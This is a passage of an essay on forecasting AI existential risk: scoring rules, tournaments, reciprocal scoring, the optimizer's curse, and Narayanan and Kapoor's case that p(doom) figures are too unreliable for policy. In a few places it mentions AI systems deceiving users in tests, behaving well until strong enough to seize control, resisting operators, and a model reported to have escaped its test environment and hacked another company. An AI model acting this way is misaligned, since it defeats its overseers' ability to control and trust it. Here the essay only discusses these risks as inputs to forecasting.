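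The forecasters in this tournament had no table of past frequencies for most questions, but their exact numbers still carried information that verbal estimates would have lost. The experiment refutes the claim, which critics of AI estimates sometimes make, that a probability for a unique event is meaningless without such a table.

Forecasters' results on short-term questions don't show that anyone's exact number for AI catastrophe is informative. Those forecasters answered hundreds of questions that closed within months, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that feedback on forecasts of extinction. Before the 2022 tournament began, two of its organisers and a colleague described forecasting tournaments as poorly matched to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022,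 *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

Rounding these estimates to the intelligence analysts' categories would erase most of the disagreement the tournament uncovered, including differences that could matter to a government. The analysts' lowest category covers everything up to 5%, so the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and an estimate of one in a million would all become "remote". However, it's hard to see what evidence could distinguish 0.38% from 0.3% or 0.5%, since some people's answers changed by a factor of a million with the wording of the question, and the superforecasters differed among themselves by many factors of ten.

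## Whether skill at forecasting rare catastrophes can be measured

Nobody can check a 3% or a 0.38% forecast of extinction against the outcome, so an alternative is to judge the forecaster by their record on other questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record of practical length would reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored.

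### Two scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

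The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, bases all its scores on this rule, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

Both scoring rules are proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90% (lower is better).

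The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities very differently, because the Brier score depends on the absolute size of an error and the log score on its ratio. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared them on a map of Italy divided into about 9,000 squares, nearly all with a very small chance of an earthquake within five years. A forecast four times too high everywhere did better under the log score than one a thousand times too low, but worse under the Brier score. For any unlikely event, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than one that is more than twice the true probability.

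### F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports the true probability every time. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event with a true chance of one in a million. They find that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

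G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below that floor, which are a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is about ε/4 under the log score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the log score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier score.

The noise in the scores is far larger than F's advantage. Most of the events are like coin tosses and close elections, on which even a perfect forecaster scores well or badly by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule, whatever the value of ε. Averaging N scores reduces the typical error to √(0.1/N), and F reliably comes out ahead only when this error is well below F's advantage. The N required therefore grows with the inverse square of the advantage, as 1/ε⁴ under the log score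 and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion.

These are rough orders of magnitude that ignore constant factors. With them included, each forecaster would need about 2 billion forecasts under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor slightly understate the problem on their own assumptions.

### The same experiment with shared questions

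Most of the difficulty comes from the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events. Contestants in a tournament normally answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out the case where F and G do too, but the rest of their set-up is enough to work it out.

Suppose F and G answer the same 100,000 questions. On about 99,000 of them the true probability is at least 1%, so F and G give identical answers, and luck on those questions can't affect the difference between their scores. (Serafini and colleagues' formula for the variance of a score difference gives zero when the forecasts agree.) On the remaining 1,000 or so, the true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five of these events should happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. The only remaining noise is how far the actual number falls above or below five. F outscores G with a probability of about 93% under the log score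 and 95% under the Brier score.

F's advantage per question under the log score is still ε²/4, but the standard deviation of the *difference* between the two scores is only ε/2. After N questions, the ratio of advantage to noise is (ε/2)√N. It has to reach about 1.6, which takes roughly 10/ε² questions. Under the Brier score, the advantage (ε³/3) and the noise (ε²/√3) are both much smaller, so the number of questions needed is about the same.

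| Forecasts needed for F to be 95% likely to outscore G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, constants ignored | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

A hundred thousand questions is still far more than any human tournament has asked. But the 99,000 on which F and G agree don't help tell them apart, so an organiser who could identify the other 1,000 in advance would get the same result by asking only those. A tournament of 1,000 questions would be large but possible, especially for AI forecasters, which can answer hundreds of questions a week.

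Outscoring a forecaster also doesn't prove that the forecaster exaggerates. A 95% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require four or five times as many questions. Serafini and colleagues apply this stricter kind of test to 10,000 events that each have a true chance of 1 in 3,000. It has only a 15% chance of detecting that a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 is exaggerating.

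### Many rare events and a single one

G's exaggeration is mostly mild. The average true probability on the low questions is half of G's 1%, and hardly any of those questions concern one-in-a-million events. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about forecasters who are wrong by orders of magnitude, and such forecasters are much easier to detect.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a probability of 1%, and another gives each a probability of one in a million. If none happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1, because the first forecaster's estimates imply a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, for that outcome, while the second's make it almost certain. If exactly one happens, the evidence favours the first by about 500 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore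 too strong when there are many comparable events to check.

The events have to be independent, or nearly so, because three hundred questions about the consequences of one pandemic are closer to one test of forecasting skill than to three hundred.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about unique events. If Hubinger's decade ends without human extinction, that will favour an estimate of one in a million over one of 10% by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% *a year* could be tested in the way just described, but the test would take 300 years. If someone thought extinction was very unlikely and it happened, nobody would be left to record the error.

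Most existing track records lack the questions needed to measure skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments in which superforecasters earned their name asked more than 400 questions over four years, chosen because experts put their probability between 10% and 90%. If those experts were right, F and G would have given the same answer to every one. The choice suited the American intelligence agencies that paid for the tournaments, because they wanted to find good forecasters quickly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend doing this with thousands of forecasters and 100 or more questions. Newer question sets have the same gap. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on testing AI forecasters, instructs an AI agent to look for questions whose answer is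 not "almost certainly true or false".

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and others called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that it does not address extreme events. In reply, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They added that neither side knew how rare an event has to be before this happens, because nobody had tested it.

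Judging forecasters only on the catastrophes that happened is misleading, because anyone who always predicts disaster will look good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, comparing an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added the same large amount to every forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times the ideal forecaster's overall, but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes.

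After an earthquake killed 309 people around L'Aquila in Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. They were acquitted only in 2015. Serafini and colleagues put the estimated chance of a strong earthquake there, in the days before it struck, at around 1 in 1,000, and one earthquake can't show that such a figure was wrong.

Skill at forecasting rare earthquakes and floods might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the analogy of someone who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

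### The penalty for saying zero

The log score is asymmetric in the other direction. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the score is minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who are unsure, as everyone is about AI, will rationally report the higher end of their range.

This is partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, which is far above the median of 0.1% but far below the top of the range. The same is true under the Brier score. The mean is also the right number to use for a decision, as the earlier example of the sound and rotten bridges showed, so it is hard to call this estimate inflated.

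Caution is a better reason to expect inflated estimates. *Lossed in translation* describes work that found that forecasters who dislike risk shade their answers away from 0 and 1, even under a proper scoring rule. Reporting 0.1% instead of one in a million lowers a forecaster's log score by about 0.001 points if nothing happens and raises it by about 6.9 points if the catastrophe occurs. Nobody would notice this shading in a record of ordinary length. Caution could easily raise a tiny estimate a thousandfold, but it can't explain why someone says 10%.

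Forecasters also have an incentive to report too low a probability if the catastrophe would prevent them from being paid. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm goes bankrupt and will be paid after the quarter ends. The adviser gets nothing if the firm fails, so the most profitable answer is zero. A prize for accurate forecasts of human extinction has the same problem.

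### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

*Reciprocal scoring* scores forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the median forecast of another group. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best guess at its median is their own best guess at the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can settle, and the 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions.

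The weak point is that each person must expect the others to work hard. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, all find 100 million with a quick search, or all reach 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that the low-effort outcomes are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one person always works hard, and if those who work hard expect each other to reach the same answer.

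In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, another for prizes based on reciprocal scoring, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group did as well as the Brier group, and both did clearly better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

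Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't quite test the method, because participants were predicting a panel of 17 superforecasters rather than one another. They may have expected the panel to be close to the truth, and the superforecasters themselves were competing on real outcomes. With extinction, neither group's forecasts can be scored against real outcomes. Experts may also keep quiet about something that only they know, because the other group's median is unlikely to reflect it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

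More encouragingly, Lehmann reports a 2025 study of low-probability events in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy as much as the Brier score did. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that small groups of forecasters, picked for how well they predicted other people's views, could come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Predicting one's peers therefore seems to be related to forecasting skill, at least on questions where there is something to find out. Lehmann still thinks the evidence for this family of methods is too thin to recommend them yet.

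Narayanan and Kapoor identify a further problem with forecasts of AI risk. The medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so a forecaster who is paid to predict other forecasters' answers can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust it slightly. Later estimates might then agree more closely without anyone having learned anything. This is most likely where research changes people's answers least, and few participants in 2022 changed their minds about AI.

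### Smaller harms as a test

Another partial remedy is to ask about disasters that are bad but not rare. For example, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying each group's 2050 figure by one in four gives a chance of about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

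These forecasts can be scored within a few years, but the outcome will hardly help to choose between the groups, because they predict almost the same thing. If the event happens by 2050, that favours the superforecasters by only 1.13 to 1. It would distinguish both groups somewhat more from the public, who gave it 35%. A useful test needs a question on which people with high and low estimates of extinction risk disagree.

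Forecasts of quantities are more informative about skill than forecasts of yes-or-no events. The same panel forecast the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. New data each year show the size and direction of any error.

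It is much less clear that skill at forecasting such harms carries over to extinction. Small and large earthquakes come from the same process, so counting the small ones helps to estimate how often large ones occur. Suppose AI disasters worked the same way. A global catastrophe, with over 800 million deaths, is about 16 million times as large as an event with 50. If disasters become half as frequent with every tenfold increase in deaths, about one in 150 of the events that kill at least 50 people would reach that size. If they become a tenth as frequent, only one in 16 million would. We couldn't tell from a decade of small accidents which rate holds all the way up to a global catastrophe.

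Smaller harms may also arise through a different process than a catastrophe would. The panel most often expected them to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A power cut caused by faulty software is little evidence about whether a capable system would try to take control. If such a system behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed, there might be no smaller harms to count beforehand.

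Smaller disasters could make a large one less likely if governments react to them as some of the panel expected. A forecaster who correctly predicted many small harms might then badly misjudge the risk of a large one.

The cause of a smaller harm therefore matters more than its size. A $100 billion loss from an AI system that resisted its operators would be directly relevant to Carlsmith's fourth step, about damage from power-seeking systems, while an equal loss from a programming error would not. If a forecasting question is defined only by deaths and dollars, both losses count as the same event.

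## The case that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records are one step in a longer argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024, they conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's probability of extinction by AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

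1. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases.
2. No theory exists from which anyone could deduce the probability.
3. The published figures are therefore personal judgments, and no track record shows whose judgment to trust.
4. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine.
5. So governments shouldn't use these figures to justify restrictions.

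Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as academic research, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A podcast episode, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, but they don't deny that a unique event can have a probability. On that point they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). They object that the evidence behind these particular numbers is too poor, though they allow that this could in theory change.

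Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones, which they favour. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought revealed little about whether AI could replace workers. They wrote that if they believed the forecast in the ordinary sense of "parity", they would want the safe transition to such AI to be a global priority. A kind of forecast they consider legitimate could therefore lead them to reverse much of their policy advice, even if no one estimated the chance of extinction.

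### Past cases and theory

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. Coin tosses need very little. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses for comparison, which insurers can tolerate. International politics takes more intuition, since Greece leaving the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think extinction by AI takes far more still. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

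If similarity is a matter of degree, it is too strong to say that no past cases are similar to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, itself treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects to inferring that continuity from the claim that AI's impacts will arrive gradually. But if the history of the internet is evidence that people will keep AI under control, it is also evidence about the probability that they won't.

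Alexander shows that such comparisons can rule out some estimates but don't determine one. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so the estimate should start low. But AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so nobody can just count inventions and treat AI as a typical one.

A later critique, Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that calling the number a personal credence doesn't avoid the difficulty, because anyone who assigns a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. "New technology going wrong" suggests a different figure from "species-level catastrophe". This is right, but the insurer has the same problem, since a driver belongs to a city, an age group and a class of car owners. The problem becomes serious only when the plausible classes give widely different figures. For AI they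 do, so I would weaken the first premise to say that past cases leave a very wide range of probabilities.

The second premise is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can do this because he has worked out everything about the suspect's plans except which plaster bust hides a jewel. Their real-world example is asteroid risk, where researchers have a record of past impacts and can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI, which assumes that it needs as much as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, the estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

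Cosmos Institute distinguishes between *proximate* and *ultimate* estimates. During the COVID pandemic, the proximate estimates included the hospitalisation rate, and the ultimate one was the share of infected people who die. Epidemiologists had models for estimating the second from the first, and they then used recorded deaths to confirm or correct the result. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its users in a laboratory or how often a safety technique fails, but they have no tested model for estimating the chance of extinction from those rates.

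Still, the proximate findings are relevant to the ultimate question. If the best safety techniques began failing in 90% of tests instead of 10%, most people would rightly raise their estimates of the risk, but the test results wouldn't show how much to raise them.

### Judgment without a track record

The remaining basis for estimates is judgment, and forecasters' judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters' estimates were 1% or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor found ordinary speculation in the participants' written reasons. Participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or leave for space and ignore us. Narayanan and Kapoor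 see no special knowledge in these reasons that would make a forecaster's hunch better than a reader's.

They add that if anyone's figures deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that experts forecast less well. But on the tournament questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

Alexander argues in defence of such estimates that a probability isn't meant to convey how much the speaker knows. Someone can say 50% about a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, or an unfamiliar device whose outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails". All three answers are equally correct, though they rest on very different amounts of knowledge, and a listener can ask how much the speaker knows. If the leader of a Mars programme calls a landing by 2050 "unlikely", its funders will want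 to know whether that means 5% or 25%.

I find this convincing about language, but less so when Alexander adds that a person with no knowledge at all should put the chance of AI destroying the world at 50%. If the future is divided into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, the same reasoning seems to give each a one-third chance. Someone with no knowledge can't arrive at a number until the categories have been chosen. Alexander is more persuasive when he points out that nobody is that ignorant.

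Numbers still have one advantage, which is that other people can check whether one person's estimates are consistent with each other. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, describes two people who estimate the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

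The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. This mistake helps the argument, because the phrases "very unlikely" and "more worried" would have hidden it.

Hickman also values estimates because they show change over time. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they gave 70%, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February, which settled the question within weeks. But a rising estimate of the chance of extinction by AI might reflect new evidence or only a change of mood, and forecasters would have no similar date by which to learn which it was.

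### The number inside a refusal

As with climate damage, a decision implies a figure even when no one states one. Suppose a regulator could delay the release of an AI model at a cost of $1 billion, and the delay would halve the chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The delay is worth its cost if the accident's probability is above 2%. A regulator who weighs only these costs and allows the release without delay is acting as if the probability were lower.

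Critics can fairly reply that "below 2%" is only a bound, which is much easier to defend than an estimate. Governments may also refuse for reasons unrelated to probability, such as a right to publish. And Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an official probability of the next one, by funding several approaches at once, preferring cheap steps they can reverse, and setting thresholds of visible harm that trigger further action. These points are sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much money to spend, and that amount depends on whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten.

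Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. Hickman asks how large that increase would be. A reader commenting under their essay raised a more basic objection: if the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either. The reader accepted their proposal that policies should work across a range of possible risk levels, and asked that the range include high ones.

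I think the best reply to this argument is that premises 1 to 3 apply to every estimate, so they can't justify a low one as the default. Anyone who rejects Hubinger's 10% on these grounds also has to reject "negligible".

### Reasons the public can examine

Premise 4 doesn't depend on whether the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a principle from liberal political thought that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on open AI models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify. Many people and companies benefit from these models, so a government that banned them would have to explain why, and it could not do so by citing several forecasters' feeling that the risk was about 10%.

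*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, mostly concerns the misuse of AI. It describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary and so harder to justify. First, the intervention acts on anticipated harm before it has occurred. Second, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. Third, it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance by emergency order. A rule that companies must report serious accidents has almost none of these features. A ban on open models has the first two, and also the third if a president simply declares it.

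The history of encryption policy partly supports this argument. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger, restricted its export, proposed back doors for the police and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the public has accepted greater state powers at other times, such as when terrorists began using dynamite.

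The legitimacy argument works against a bare number, but much less against the reasons given for it. A legislator can defend a safety rule without citing a p(doom), by pointing out that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Voters can examine that incident and argue about what follows from it.

The argument also relies on the premise that leaving AI alone is the neutral option. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this in a footnote, arguing that high estimates carry the burden of proof because they are being used to justify restrictions. They say they would scrutinise low estimates just as hard if anyone used those to restrict freedom. But a low estimate can also be used to justify exposing people to a risk they never agreed to. Nuclear regulators don't wait for a meltdown before asking the operator to show that a reactor is safe. The two sides disagree mostly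 about whether AI is more like a reactor or more like encryption, and a rule about the burden of proof can't settle that.

Their alternative is *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. They would help hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws and have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully. They argue that restrictions gain little time because rivals match the leading AI systems within months, so these defences are needed anyway. This is a good argument about misuse, but a weaker answer to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, which is what Carlsmith and Hubinger are estimating. Screening DNA orders better would close off one route to disaster, but people still wouldn't know whether the system could find another.

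### Whether the estimates run too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that will find it easier to imagine AI ending it. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting attracts people from the same circles. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this to philosophy of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but that is poor evidence about what philosophers in general believe.

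The comparison is apt for safety researchers but less so for the wider profession, where selection can work the other way. Someone who thought AI had an even chance of killing everyone might refuse to build it, and so would be missing from a survey of people who build AI.

The *optimizer's curse* is a subtler source of inflation. When people rank many options by uncertain estimates, the top option is often first partly because its estimate was too high. Suppose threat A actually has a 0.25% chance of ending humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. If an analyst estimates 2% for A and 1.1% for B, A ranks first because the analyst overestimated it by a factor of eight.

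titotal, who also criticised the *AI 2027* model, simulated this for existential threats. In each run an analyst ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at one in ten million and follow a power law, so that threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. Each estimate is wrong by a random factor, which about two thirds of the time is no more than 100 either way. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true one of 0.00002%. Across thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

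The overestimate is so large because the errors vary far more than the true probabilities do. The biggest of 100 such errors is typically a factor of about 80,000, while nine tenths of the true probabilities lie between one in ten million and one in a million, so the ranking is almost entirely the result of error. With ten threats instead of 100, titotal's overestimate drops to a factor of about 1,000. If the typical error were also a factor of 10 instead of 100, it would drop to roughly 25.

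The true probabilities are also a guess. titotal chose a power law because many dangers roughly follow one, including earthquakes and war deaths. But those laws describe large and small events of the same kind, and titotal admits that the chances of extinction from different causes may not follow one. If a few threats are far more dangerous than the rest, errors are less likely to make a minor threat look worse than them. When titotal tried a somewhat more uneven spread, the curse shrank, but not by much.

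The curse would disappear if analysts started from how dangerous threats usually are and moved away from that only as far as the evidence justified. titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make this correction formally. Some make it informally, as Alexander does by starting from all the technologies that did not cause an existential catastrophe.

So I'd accept the direction of the effect but not its size. If Hubinger's 10% were 25 times too high, the risk would still be thousands of times that from asteroids over the same decade (about one in a million), but if it were 60,000 times too high, the two risks would be similar. The curse also exaggerates poorly understood threats more than well-studied ones, because larger errors produce more extreme estimates. When titotal gave half the threats larger errors than the rest, the top speculative threat typically looked 175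 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was really about a quarter as dangerous.

There are also reasons to expect errors in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such reasons but set them aside as less persuasive. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes both kinds seriously. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to put the chance of a Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years below 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. But people also ignore warnings of natural disasters because they expect the future to resemble the present, and they avoid information that might distress them.

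Gowers admits that he had resisted thinking about extinction by AI because he was afraid of the duties it might bring. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face without working to reduce it. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Some people may keep a low estimate of the risk simply because they never look into it.

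Correcting an estimate for bias can introduce a new bias. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) describes cutting an earlier estimate to 3.38% to allow for biases and other factors that the underlying model missed. A year later, Robins thought this adjustment had been "completely wrong" and had lowered the figure more than tenfold. Some of the underlying probabilities had also risen.

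Nobody knows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The only bias anyone has checked against outcomes is the tendency to underestimate AI progress, which concerns what AI can do, not whether it will kill people.

### What listeners hear

An estimate can also do harm when people misunderstand it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings, so everyone might as well leave out the numbers.

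I think the story supports the opposite conclusion. The experts all understood how likely 15% is, but disagreed about whether a 15% chance of catastrophe is compatible with optimism. They could have that disagreement only because Khan had given the number. If she had said she was optimistic despite some risk, the same experts would probably have agreed.

The stronger complaint is that people assume an expert's number comes from a method. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific, as if he knew something other people don't. Gold adds that Hubinger left college in 2019, and that expertise in aligning AI is narrow when the question also involves biology, infrastructure and government. Gold grants that such probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, and objects only to announcing them in public.

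These figures can change when people repeat them. In an article explaining why readers shouldn't trust Hubinger's estimate, Shendruk accidentally altered it by giving the deadline as 2030, where Hubinger had written "within the next decade". If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before 2030, so Shendruk's version more than doubled the risk for that period.

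Alexander thinks listeners should treat an expert's figure as a sign that a knowledgeable person has arguments worth reading, so "Yoshua Bengio says 20%" is the same sort of statement as "climatologists believe the planet is warming". But climatologists mostly agree with each other. Cosmos Institute compares experts on AI risk to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put a patient's chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The patient could still read each doctor's reasons, but would be foolish to pick one doctor's number and act on it.

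In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, is harsher. He compares AI forecasters to earlier prophets of doom whose computers gave them "illusory objectivity", above all the modellers behind *The Limits to Growth* in the 1970s. He also cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls such quantified assessments "technologies of hubris". They turn a decision that affects everyone into a technical matter on which only technical people get a say. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about legitimacy, and it applies well to *AI 2027*, because it took a computational physicist to refute that report's graphs. It hardly applies to Hubinger's post, which wasn't technical and which anyone could disagree with within minutes, as thousands of people presumably did.

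Recht's comparison with failed prophecies is limited, because nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. His more original point is that forecasts like *AI 2027* are "design documents". They compile what engineers and executives say they intend to build, so a correct forecast partly shows that rich companies did what they had planned. If so, forecasts of AI's capabilities deserve more trust than ordinary technology forecasts, though the forecasters deserve less credit. This reasoning doesn't support forecasts of extinction, unless one accepts Recht's claim that the companies want a machine god that either kills us or keeps us as pets.

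Harford questions the purpose of the figures, noting that people make predictions to pass the time, attract attention and build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Even a sincere and accurate forecast can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford describes planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to whether it would come from mainframes or, as happened, from laptops and game consoles.

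A government that learned the true p(doom) would be in a similar position. It would know how worried to be, but not whether to spend its money on securing laboratories, inspecting AI companies or negotiating a treaty. To decide that, it would need to know how the catastrophe was likely to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure, not to stop publishing, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. Carlsmith's report also meets that standard, whatever one thinks of its answer, but a percentage in a social media post doesn't.

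## Intervals and degrees of belief in place of a single probability

A bare percentage leaves out the reasoning behind an estimate and how firm the estimate is. Suppose machine A blows up once in every ten uses. Machine B came from one of two factories, and nobody knows which. One factory's machines never blow up, and the other's blow up once in every five uses. If the two factories are equally likely, A and B each have a 10% chance of exploding the first time somebody switches them on.

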